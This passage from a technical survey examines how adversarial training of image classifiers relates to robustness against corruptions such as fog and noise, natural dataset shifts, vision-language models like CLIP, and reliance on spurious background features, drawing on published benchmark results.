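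In a further experiment, Yin and colleagues changed the frequencies directly by training a CIFAR-10 network behind a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail from every image before the network receives it. This network was more accurate than the ordinary one on Gaussian blur (89.3% versus 72.7%) but less accurate in fog (81.9% versus 90.0%) and on reduced contrast (69.2% versus 82.3%). On ImageNet, a high-pass filter, which removes broad patterns, had the opposite effect, raising accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowering accuracy in Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%. These results are better evidence than the heat maps because the filter changes only which frequencies reach the network. On CIFAR-10, however, the high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, including fog.

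Adversarial training also changes which attacks succeed. Successful perturbations were spread over all frequencies for the ordinary network but were mostly low-frequency for the adversarially trained one. This fits the idea that training moved the decision boundary away from the data in some directions but not in others.

The frequency account clearly fails in one case, as Yin and colleagues report. They trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. If frequency were the whole explanation, this network should have done well in fog. Instead, it was less accurate than the ordinary network at every fog severity, with 46.3% accuracy against 74.3% at the highest. The training did reduce errors on single low-frequency waves, so it worked as intended, but the benefit did not extend to fog. Yin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a network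 can ignore high frequencies because they contain little of a photograph's content, but cannot ignore low ones. The frequency account is therefore a good guide to which corruptions adversarial training will help with, but is less useful for finding what would help in fog.

Some methods can improve robustness to noise without reducing accuracy in fog or at reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that its developers had tuned for accuracy on clean images. Even after they removed the brightness and contrast operations, which overlap with the benchmark, it raised accuracy from 67.7% to 78.3% on shot noise, from 90.0% to 94.6% in fog and from 82.3% to 95.3% at reduced contrast.

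### How a brightness change compares with the usual budgets

Corruptions are also much larger than the perturbations in adversarial tests. Suppose that a camera's exposure drifts and all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image rise by 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. The size of the change is:

- in the ℓ2 norm, √(3,072 × 0.1²) = 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54;
- in the ℓ∞ norm, 0.1.

Brightening every pixel by about 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale makes a picture look only a little lighter to a person, but it is 11 times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and more than 3 times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The largest uniform brightening within the ℓ2 budget is 0.009, or about two of the 255 brightness levels. Within the ℓ∞ budget it is eight levels. A norm-bounded robustness result covers uniform brightening only up to those sizes, even if the result is a proof, which is why certified models can still fail in fog.

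Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured the average ℓ2 size of all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at each of the five severities. Of the 75 combinations, only the mildest defocus blur, at 0.43, was below 0.5. Fog ranged from 2.81 to 10.20.

The size of a corruption alone is also a poor predictor of how much it lowers accuracy. Brightness changes ranged in size from 2.26 to 12.95 and Gaussian noise only from 2.19 to 5.34, yet an ordinary network correctly classified 93.3% of the brightened images and 47.1% of the noisy ones. Raising the attack budget to include realistic brightness changes would not solve the problem either. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 5.54 could make any change within that limit, including ones that alter what the picture shows, so the correct label would no longer be certain.

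### Why early studies disagreed

Researchers drew opposite conclusions from experiments of this kind. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into five broad classes, such as birds and dogs, and tested them on ten changes: Gaussian noise, blur, periodic interference, obstruction, contrast, brightness, colour, translation, rotation and vertical flips. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on changed images by its accuracy on clean ones.

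The ordinary network's average score was 0.85. Of four networks trained against different attacks, three also averaged 0.85 and the fourth averaged 0.84. A network trained on all ten changes averaged 0.97 but still had almost no robustness to attacks with full access to it. It scored 0.02 under the one-step attack, the same as the ordinary network.

The second finding is strong evidence that training on common changes need not give any protection from attacks. The first is weaker evidence, because its flat average combines large gains and losses. Training against PGD raised the score for noise from 0.81 to 0.95 and for blur from 0.78 to 0.94. It lowered the score for contrast from 0.87 to 0.75, for brightness from 0.94 to 0.87 and for translation from 0.89 to 0.81. The two kinds of robustness are clearly related here, positively for some changes and negatively for others.

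Kireev and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about adversarial training by varying the budget. On CIFAR-10-C, a network with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 74.6%. Adversarial training with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%, but a budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%. The ℓ2 results show what happened to individual corruptions:

| Corruption | ε = 0 (ordinary) | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
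|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Average accuracy on corruptions peaks at ε = 0.1, a fifth of the usual budget. Training with a larger budget lowers it, so Kireev and colleagues warn against choosing the most adversarially robust model for its performance on corruptions. In fog and at reduced contrast, accuracy falls even at ε = 0.01 and keeps falling as the budget grows.

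On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best ℓ2 budget raised average accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%, so the large average gain may be specific to small images. Kireev and colleagues chose each budget by its score on the test corruptions, which could have inflated the results. However, selecting on four other corruptions led to the same budget in all but one case, and the test accuracy did not change in that case.

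The budget explains much of the difference between these results and those of Laugros and colleagues, who drew the strength of each training attack at random. On the usual scale, the strength ranged from about 1/255 to 13/255 and averaged 7/255. Kireev and colleagues also found no average benefit near that strength. Ford and colleagues' network did gain a few points at 8/255, but Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to its larger architecture and other training settings.

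How training uses the adversarial images also matters. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which trains a network on clean and adversarial images together but gives the adversarial images their own batch normalisation layers. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values according to their average and spread in the current batch of images. AdvProp uses separate layers because these statistics differ between clean and adversarial images. The finished network does not use the extra layers. AdvProp improved the results of EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet network, by 0.7% on ordinary images and 6.5% on ImageNet-C.

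Kireev and colleagues also tested AdvProp on CIFAR-10-C. Its accuracy in fog was 88.2%, about the same as with ordinary training and far above the 77.5% from ℓ2 adversarial training. It still lost almost 8 points on reduced contrast, and it gained less in Gaussian noise than ℓ2 adversarial training (77.0% against 83.4%). Its average accuracy, 82.9%, was about the same as that of the plain methods. Separate normalisation therefore removes most of the loss in fog but gives up some of the gain in noise.

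The effect of training on Gaussian noise also depends on the procedure. When Kireev and colleagues added noise of a fixed strength to every training image, the network adapted to that strength and did worse on weaker noise. Adding it to only half the images in each batch raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, and on ImageNet-100 from 46.7% to 55.2%. A study that compares adversarial training with the version that adds noise to every image will make adversarial training look better than it is.

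Finally, the average depends on which image changes it includes. Noise and blur account for seven of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C (three noise, four blur) but only two of the ten changes that Laugros and colleagues used. If their results were reweighted to the ImageNet-C proportions, the ordinary network would score 0.83 and the PGD-trained one 0.88, so the same measurements would show a benefit from adversarial training.

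Even with a fixed set of corruptions, two reasonable averages can disagree. In Yin and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 81.0%, but mean corruption error worsened from 100 to 108. Mean corruption error divides the error on each corruption by a baseline network's error before averaging. The baseline here was the ordinary network instead of AlexNet, so corruptions that the ordinary network handles well get great weight. Error on fog rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7, while error on shot noise fell from 32.3% to 17.3%, a ratio of 0.5. The improvement on shot noise is almost as large in percentage points, but too small as a ratio to offset the increase on fog.

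### Driving perception

The experiments from 2019 to 2021 classified single images, often tiny ones, and mostly used convolutional networks, which build their answer by combining neighbouring pixels. Many newer vision models are transformers, whose attention mechanism lets any part of the image influence the result for any other part. In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues compared 14 models, covering both types, on 500 street scenes from the Cityscapes driving dataset. These models label every pixel as road, car, person and so on.

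For the natural corruptions, they divided each image into squares of 256 × 256 pixels and applied brightness changes, synthetic snow or Gaussian noise to about half of them, chosen at random. They measured accuracy separately inside and outside the altered squares. For the attacks, they changed each pixel value in one small square at the centre of the image by at most 16/255 or 32/255, and measured accuracy only outside that square.

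The transformer SegFormer-B1 handled noise better than DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone, a mainly convolutional model that is about as accurate on clean images. With the strongest Gaussian noise, SegFormer-B1 reached 42.2% accuracy inside the noisy squares and 77.7% outside them, compared with 16.3% and 58.1% for DeepLabV3. Under attack, however, the DeepLabV3 model was much more robust than a transformer. Attacking a square of 100 × 100 pixels cut the transformer's accuracy in the rest of the image from 73% to 25% at the smaller budget and 17% at the larger.

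Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute both results to attention. A transformer can use the clean parts of an image to interpret a noisy part, but the same connections let an attacked part disturb the labels everywhere else. If this is right, attention makes the model more robust to noise but less robust to attacks.

The reversal supports only limited conclusions, for several reasons. The transformers' advantage inside the altered squares was clear only for noise. In the heaviest snow, SegFormer-B1 scored 21.1% inside the squares, while two DeepLabV3 models scored 22.3% and 25.2%. The attack figures are also cumulative. The researchers attacked the same square several times, aiming each time at pixels that were still correct, and counted a pixel as wrong if any attempt succeeded, so the errors may not all come from a single altered image. The corruptions were drawn at random, so they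 are less comparable to the attacks than a search for the worst weather would be.

None of the 14 models had adversarial training, so these results don't show how such training would affect a driving model. But an engineer who chose between existing models by their resistance to local attacks could pick the one that copes worse with sensor noise. Combining models may avoid this trade-off. A suitably weighted average of the outputs of a transformer and a convolutional model made fewer errors in noise than the convolutional model alone and kept most of that model's resistance to attacks.

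Accuracy on ordinary data may be a more useful predictor of performance in simulated weather. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, tested 33 models that turn images from a car's cameras, in some cases combined with laser measurements, into a map of its surroundings seen from above. The eight corruptions included fog, snow, darkness, motion blur and the loss of whole cameras. Models that did better on the standard data also tended to do better on the corrupted data, though they did not necessarily lose a smaller share of their performance. Using a longer history of frames helped considerably. The benchmark contains no adversarial attacks, so it does not test whether measuring adversarial robustness would improve the prediction.

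Higher accuracy has not brought the same benefit against attacks on detectors that use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. When attackers shift the coordinates of the measured points, recent detectors are as vulnerable as older ones.

All of these comparisons used simulated fog and snow. Agnihotri and colleagues found that simulated snow predicts results in real snow well, but simulated fog is a poor guide to real fog. The large losses that adversarial training causes in simulated fog are a good reason to test the pedestrian detector in recorded fog, but we can't use them to estimate how many more people it would miss there.

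## Robustness to natural dataset shift once accuracy is controlled for

A pedestrian detector that works in fog may still fail in a new city, where the streets, the people and the camera all differ. Test sets of unmodified photographs, such as ImageNetV2, measure the effect of such changes. A model's accuracy on these photographs mostly reflects its accuracy on the original test set. Taori and colleagues fitted a line to the scaled accuracies of 78 networks with ordinary ImageNet training, and it explained almost all of the variation in their ImageNetV2 results (r² = 1.00 to two decimals). If a researcher switches to a better architecture and also adds adversarial training, the architecture alone may therefore explain a rise in ImageNetV2 accuracy.

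### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. Model A falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. Model B is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with only 5 for model A.

A fair comparison needs a baseline, the accuracy on shifted data that is normal for a model with a given standard accuracy x. Taori and colleagues call this baseline β(x) and estimate it from standard models only, meaning those with no robustness intervention and no extra training data:

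logit β(x) = a·logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The logit scale stretches the ends of the range, so a step from 90% to 91% counts for more than a step from 50% to 51%. With acc₁ for accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ for accuracy on the shifted one, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Suppose the fit gives a = 1 and b = −0.6. The baseline is then 69% for model A and 83% for model B, so effective robustness is about +6 points for A and about −7 points for B.

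Relative robustness measures what an intervention does to a particular model. If f′ is the version of f with the intervention, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

If model A were the result of adversarially training model B, its relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1 point. The training would have raised effective robustness by 13 points and still produced a model that makes more errors on both test sets. The two measures are linked by

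τ(f′) = [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)] + [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))].

The second bracket is the loss due to lower standard accuracy, here 69 − 83 = −14 points. Effective robustness measures the effect of training beyond the change in standard accuracy, and relative robustness measures whether the user gets better accuracy under the shift. Taori and colleagues call an intervention useful only if both are positive.

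### Correlations across 204 models

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which included natural test sets, 38 types of corruption and PGD attacks. The attacks took 100 steps, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and ℓ2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.5. The paper then left out the standard models and correlated effective robustness on each natural test set with robustness to corruptions and with robustness to attacks.

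| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single video frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single video frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst of neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst of neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
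| ImageNet-R (drawings, toys and other renditions) | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A correlation of −0.05 accounts for about 0.25% of the variation between models, so the attack score is useless for predicting effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Nearly all values of ρ on ImageNetV2 also lie between −1.4 and 2.1 points, so no intervention made much difference and there was very little variation to predict.

One adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of about 60% under the attacks, compared with 21% for the ordinary version. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was also higher, at 0.5 points compared with −0.8. But its standard accuracy was nearly 14 points lower, so it made many more errors on ImageNetV2 too.

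A weak correlation can look strong when accuracy isn't controlled for. An earlier study of video found correlations near 0.95 between robustness across frames and accuracy on colour corruptions. In the larger testbed, with accuracy controlled for, the corresponding correlations were about 0.1 to 0.5. Taori and colleagues attribute the difference partly to standard accuracy, which raises both scores, and partly to their more carefully cleaned video data.

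### Neighbouring video frames and drawings

Attack robustness did predict performance on neighbouring video frames. For each clip, the standard score uses one central frame, and the shifted score uses the worst result among that frame and up to 20 similar-looking neighbours. Adversarially trained models were less likely to make an error on a neighbouring frame than other models with similar accuracy on the central frame. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust.

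Their users usually did not benefit, though. Taori and colleagues could compare each ResNet-50 variant with its ordinary counterpart. The variants' relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on the first set and −0.7 on the second, while their effective robustness averaged 4.3 and 3.9 points. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the baseline, the variants' lower standard accuracy reduced their accuracy under shift by about 13 points on the first set and 5 on the second.

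This test resembles an attack in that the images differ little to a human eye and a single error in the neighbourhood counts as a failure. However, the frames do not lie within the usual ε of one another, because moving an edge by one pixel can change the values along it by far more than 8 brightness levels. The benefit is therefore an experimental finding that no norm-bounded guarantee implies.

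One model combined PGD training with layers that remove noise from its internal features. On ImageNet-R, it had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so it was more accurate on the renditions than its ordinary counterpart.

A cartoon of a dog is far from any photograph of a dog in every norm, so the size of the change can't explain this result. The frequency account is a more likely explanation. Drawings change fine detail, such as the texture of fur, but keep the main outlines, so a network that relies less on fine detail should perform better on them.

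Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) provide some support for this in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. They filtered out fine detail and measured how much of the frequency range a network needed to keep its correct answers. On their scale, an ordinary ResNet-50 needed 32.1 and an adversarially trained one needed 22.8. The requirement was lower with adversarial training in all 14 networks they compared.

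Methods other than adversarial training also improve performance on renditions. A ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods for distorting and mixing images, reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points. An AdvProp network had the highest accuracy of any model trained without extra data, at 57.8%. The best model trained with extra data had an effective robustness of 29.1 points.

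### Adversarial training and pre-training within one architecture

Liu and colleagues built ARES-Bench, which tests 55 ImageNet models on natural shifts, synthetic shifts and adversarial attacks. For several architectures, it includes an ordinary version, an adversarially trained one (mostly with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255), and one pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images in about 21,000 classes. The table shows one of these architectures, a modern convolutional network called ConvNeXt-B. The last column adds an ordinary ResNet-101, which has almost the same standard accuracy as the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B.

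| Test set | ConvNeXt-B, ordinary | ConvNeXt-B, pre-trained | ConvNeXt-B, adversarially trained | ResNet-101, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.8% | 85.8% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 73.7% | 76.0% | 64.9% | 65.7% |
| ObjectNet | 26.3% | 30.5% | 16.5% | 19.1% |
| ImageNet-V (difficult viewpoints) | 19.9% | 24.5% | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 51.3% | 62.0% | 56.8% | 38.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.2% | 48.8% | 43.6% | 26.4% |

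Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial and natural robustness trade off against each other for a given architecture, and their results support this for some shifts. Their benchmark includes an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each of 14 architectures. The adversarially trained version was less accurate on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-V for all 14, but more accurate on ImageNet-R for 13 of them.

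These are raw accuracies, and the comparison with ResNet-101 gives a rough idea of how much of the change is due to lost standard accuracy. Adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 8.8 points but left it only 0.8 points below ResNet-101, so nearly all of the loss is what one would expect from a less accurate model. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B is 2 to 3 points below ResNet-101 on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V, but 18 points above it on ImageNet-R. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 and an ordinary VGG19, both with about 72% standard accuracy, differ by less than half a point on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet and by almost 20 points on ImageNet-R.

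The benchmark's overall average also needs careful interpretation, because three of its ten test sets are ImageNet itself and two close variants. Vision Transformers (ViT) are the only family whose average rose with adversarial training, from 35.8% to 39.1% for ViT-B. The gain came mainly from renditions, sketches and artificially stylised images, but ViT-B still lost accuracy on ObjectNet and difficult viewpoints.

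Pre-training appears to help much more, but part of its benefit also comes from higher standard accuracy. It raised ViT-L's overall average from 35.4% to 57.4%, while standard accuracy rose from 75.2% to 85.8%. A fairer comparison is between a small pre-trained ConvNeXt (84.6% on ImageNet) and a large one without pre-training (84.3%). The pre-trained network scores 0.5 points higher on ImageNetV2, 1.6 higher on ObjectNet and 4.1 higher on ImageNet-R.

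More training data was also the only intervention Taori and colleagues found to help with several natural shifts, but its effect was uneven. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had 2.1 points of effective robustness, and the best network trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5. A network trained on 300 million images collected by Google had −0.2. Cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size, or to 125 classes, lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness. The amount of data therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may matter.

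### Vision-language models

Few of these networks resemble today's large pre-trained models. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned to match web images with their captions. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with a short description of each class, without training on ImageNet.

Models such as CLIP do much better on natural shifts. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) measured how much of its ImageNet accuracy each model kept on shifted data. On natural shifts, a large CLIP model kept 94%, against 66% for a similar transformer trained on 300 million labelled images, even though CLIP was less accurate on ImageNet (75.5% against 85.2%). On synthetic shifts, CLIP kept 68% and the other model 71%. The meta-analysis did not include adversarial attacks.

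CLIP has practically no adversarial robustness. *R-TPT* (2025), a paper on defending vision-language models, reports that a CLIP model was 0.1% accurate on attacked ImageNet images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 vision-language models with standard models built on the same image networks. Across five sets of images in altered styles, such as sketches and silhouettes, the vision-language models kept all of their accuracy on average, while the standard models kept 56%. Under attack, however, the vision-language models kept 10% of their accuracy, compared with 18% for the standard models.

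Part of CLIP's advantage may come from the test sets. Drawings are common on the web, so ImageNet-R may not be much of a shift for a model trained on web images. Hesse and colleagues found that vision-language models also outperformed other models with similarly large training sets, but equally large sets can differ greatly in variety.

In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (2023), Li, Hong and colleagues adapted CLIP models to new tasks and tested them on shifts that are rare in web images. Even a mild shift could lower these models' accuracy disproportionately compared with models trained from scratch, which is a reason not to expect the same robustness everywhere.

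In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adversarial training on CLIP by fine-tuning one of its smaller versions, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet in several ways. Two of the methods, TeCoA and FARE, are established forms of adversarial fine-tuning. GRACE is their own method, which limits changes to the original weights and keeps the model's internal representations of clean and attacked images close together. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

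| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet under attack | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 63.4% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 41.4% | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 0.0% | 63.8% | 43.3% | 60.9% |
| TeCoA | 52.5% | 24.4% | 41.1% | 25.9% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 47.4% | 13.9% | 39.0% | 28.6% | 47.8% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 25.4% | 62.6% | 42.1% | 58.5% |

On ImageNet-R, adversarial training has the opposite effect on CLIP from the one it has on networks trained only on ImageNet. TeCoA has a relative robustness of −16 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. CLIP already handles renditions well, so adversarial training has less room to improve its accuracy and more room to reduce it. TeCoA's 44.5% is still far above the 25.5% that Liu and colleagues report for VGG13, an ordinary network with 69.6% standard accuracy. TeCoA therefore still has high effective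 robustness on renditions by the standard of ImageNet-trained networks, but a CLIP user would lose accuracy by adopting it.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet, with or without adversarial training, removed most of CLIP's advantage on ImageNetV2. Before fine-tuning, CLIP's accuracy is 6.9 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. The gap grows to 11.1 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 11.4 with TeCoA and 11.6 with GRACE.

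GRACE's results suggest that the trade-off is not inevitable, since its accuracy stays within about 2 points of ordinary fine-tuning on all three shifted sets in the table. However, its accuracy under attack was measured with a single attack method, and a stronger combination of attacks could lower it. *R-TPT* avoids retraining by adjusting the text prompt at test time. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% to 47.7%, and clean-image accuracy was similar to that of a prompt-tuning method without a defence.

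*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 vision-language models. Adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP did worse than standard CLIP on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard, and on photographs of objects with misleading words stuck to them. The paper describes ordinary ImageNet accuracy as comparable but doesn't calculate effective robustness. SigLIP2, a newer family without adversarial fine-tuning, did best overall. It differs from CLIP in both data and training objective, so the comparison can't show which helped.

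### What a correlation across models shows about one model

The largest recent comparison, by Hesse and colleagues, covered 326 image models, including vision-language models. It also found no statistically significant rank correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to either style changes or corruptions. The study measured each kind of robustness as a share of the model's clean accuracy, which controls for accuracy less fully than effective robustness does.

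The lack of an overall correlation can hide large effects in opposite directions. In a comparison of 11 pairs, adversarial training raised the share of accuracy that models kept under attack from 12% to 52%. The share they kept under changes of style rose from 60% to 63%, which was not a statistically significant difference. With A1, a long training recipe that includes no attacks, the share kept under attack rose from 12% to 47%, but the share kept under style changes fell from 52% to 31%. Vision-language training lowered the share kept under attack and greatly raised the share kept under style changes. The overall correlation therefore depends on how many models of each kind the collection contains.

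A positive correlation also doesn't mean that improving one score will improve the other. In the testbed of Taori and colleagues, robustness to a change in colour saturation was one of the better predictors of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.55 on one version of the corrupted images. They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on such images. It lost 1 point of accuracy when saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.3 points, compared with −0.4 without that training.

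Even the almost perfect relation between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy among networks trained on ImageNet did not extend to CLIP without fine-tuning. CLIP scores 56.5% on ImageNetV2, nearly as much as VGG13 (57.3%), although its ImageNet accuracy is 6 points lower. Predicting CLIP's ImageNetV2 accuracy from the ImageNet-trained networks would have given a figure several points too low.

Because adversarial robustness has no general link to robustness under natural shift, ranking pedestrian detectors by it is unlikely to help the engineer pick the one that will work best in the new city. Adversarial training could still change a particular detector's performance there. The video results are a reason to consider it if a detector keeps losing pedestrians from one frame to the next, but they come from image classifiers. To find out whether it helps, the engineer would have to label photographs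 from the new city and compare the same detector with and without the training.

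## Spurious features and the side effects of adversarial training

If most pedestrians in one city's photographs are standing on pavements or zebra crossings, a detector trained on those photographs can learn to treat the stripes of a crossing as evidence of a person. The stripes are a spurious feature because they correlate with the label in the training data but don't determine it. A core feature, such as the shape of a human body, does determine the label. A detector that depends on crossings will pass a test on new photographs from the same city but miss people in a place where they walk along the road.

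*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed that adversarial training can increase a model's dependence on spurious features, even though it makes the model less sensitive to patterns that a tiny change can fake. Small attacks do less damage when a model bases its answer on many features, and the background supplies extra ones.

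### The adversarial loss and the dual norm

The theory concerns a linear model, which multiplies each feature in X by a weight in θ and adds up the results, written ⟨X, θ⟩. The true values follow Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W, where W is random noise and θ* gives every spurious feature a weight of zero. The adversarial loss is the expected squared error after the most harmful change δ within the budget:

L(θ) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² ]

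Moayeri and colleagues derive a formula for this loss that no longer contains the maximum:

1. A change δ moves the model's output by ⟨δ, θ⟩.
2. By Hölder's inequality, the largest move within the budget is ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm ‖·‖_q is called the dual of the attack's norm.
3. The attacker can always choose the direction that adds to the existing error, so the worst squared error is (|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)².
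4. If X and W are Gaussian, the average is L(θ) = σ² + 2cσε‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q², where σ² is the ordinary expected squared error and c = √(2/π), about 0.80.

Ordinary training minimises σ² alone, and its solution is θ*. Adversarial training adds a penalty that grows with the dual norm ‖θ‖_q, so weights with a slightly larger σ² but a smaller dual norm may have a lower total loss. For an ℓ2 attack, the dual norm is also ℓ2. For an ℓ∞ attack, it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, and for an ℓ1 attack, it is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute weight.

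### A two-feature example

Suppose a core feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂ both equal the signal s in training, and the model should output s. The table compares a model that uses only the core feature with one that splits its weight evenly between the two. The penalty is the dual norm ‖θ‖_q, the most an attack with ε = 1 can change the output.

| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Output in training | Penalty, ℓ2 attack | Penalty, ℓ∞ attack | Output if x₂ = −s |
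|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | s | 1 | 1 | s |
| ½ and ½ | s | √(¼ + ¼) = 0.71 | ½ + ½ = 1 | ½s − ½s = 0 |

Both models are correct on all the training data, so ordinary training gives no reason to prefer either. An ℓ2 attacker has to divide its budget between the split model's two features, and can move that model's output only 71% as far as the other's. Training against an ℓ2 attacker therefore favours the even split, however small the budget. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full ε at once, so splitting the weight does not help.

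The last column shows each model's output when the spurious feature reverses at test time. The core-only model still outputs s, but the split model outputs zero for every s because its two halves cancel. This failure involves no attacker, and no test on data like the training data would have revealed the difference between the two models.

The result for ℓ∞ depends on both features having the same scale. If the spurious feature were three times as large, x₂ = 3s, a weight of ⅓ on it alone would give the output s with an ℓ∞ penalty of only ⅓. Training against an ℓ∞ attack would then put all the weight on the spurious feature, and a reversal would turn the output into −s.

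Spurious features are usually less reliable than core ones, so Moayeri and colleagues also computed the best weights for two core features and three spurious ones that correlate with them imperfectly. Larger ℓ1 or ℓ2 budgets shifted more of the weight to the spurious features. With ℓ∞, this happened only after they scaled up the spurious features. When they disturbed the correlation, performance consistently fell more for models that could use all five features than for models restricted to the two core features.

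The theorem assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, as an object and its background roughly are. This assumption fails when the spurious feature is the object's own colour. The theorem also describes the adversarial training loss averaged over all possible data, and a network trained on limited data may not reach the minimum of that loss.

### Backgrounds in ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds

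To see whether image networks behave like the linear model, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained networks from a public collection. All were trained on ImageNet, with one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They used an ordinary network of each size as the baseline.

ImageNet-9 groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad classes and includes versions with the objects pasted onto other backgrounds. The new background comes from another image of the same class in one version and from an image of a random class in another. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two versions. Because both contain pasted objects, the gap measures the effect of a misleading background rather than the effect of pasting.

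Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger background gap than the ordinary network of the same size, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. The effect was strongest in the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5, which lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

That network is also much less accurate, scoring 56.1% on ImageNet against 75.8%. A less accurate network may depend more on context, however it was trained. Moayeri and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary network of similar accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the larger drop comes from adversarial training itself.

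The Waterbirds dataset contains images of water birds and land birds pasted onto scenes of water or land. The scene matches the bird in 95% of the training images, which creates a spurious correlation. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's internal features fixed, trained a new final layer to tell the two kinds of bird apart, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched scenes. The accuracy gap was larger than the baseline's for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. The new layer can use only the features the network already extracts, so a larger gap may mean that adversarial training had weakened the features that distinguish the birds, making the scene more useful for classifying them.

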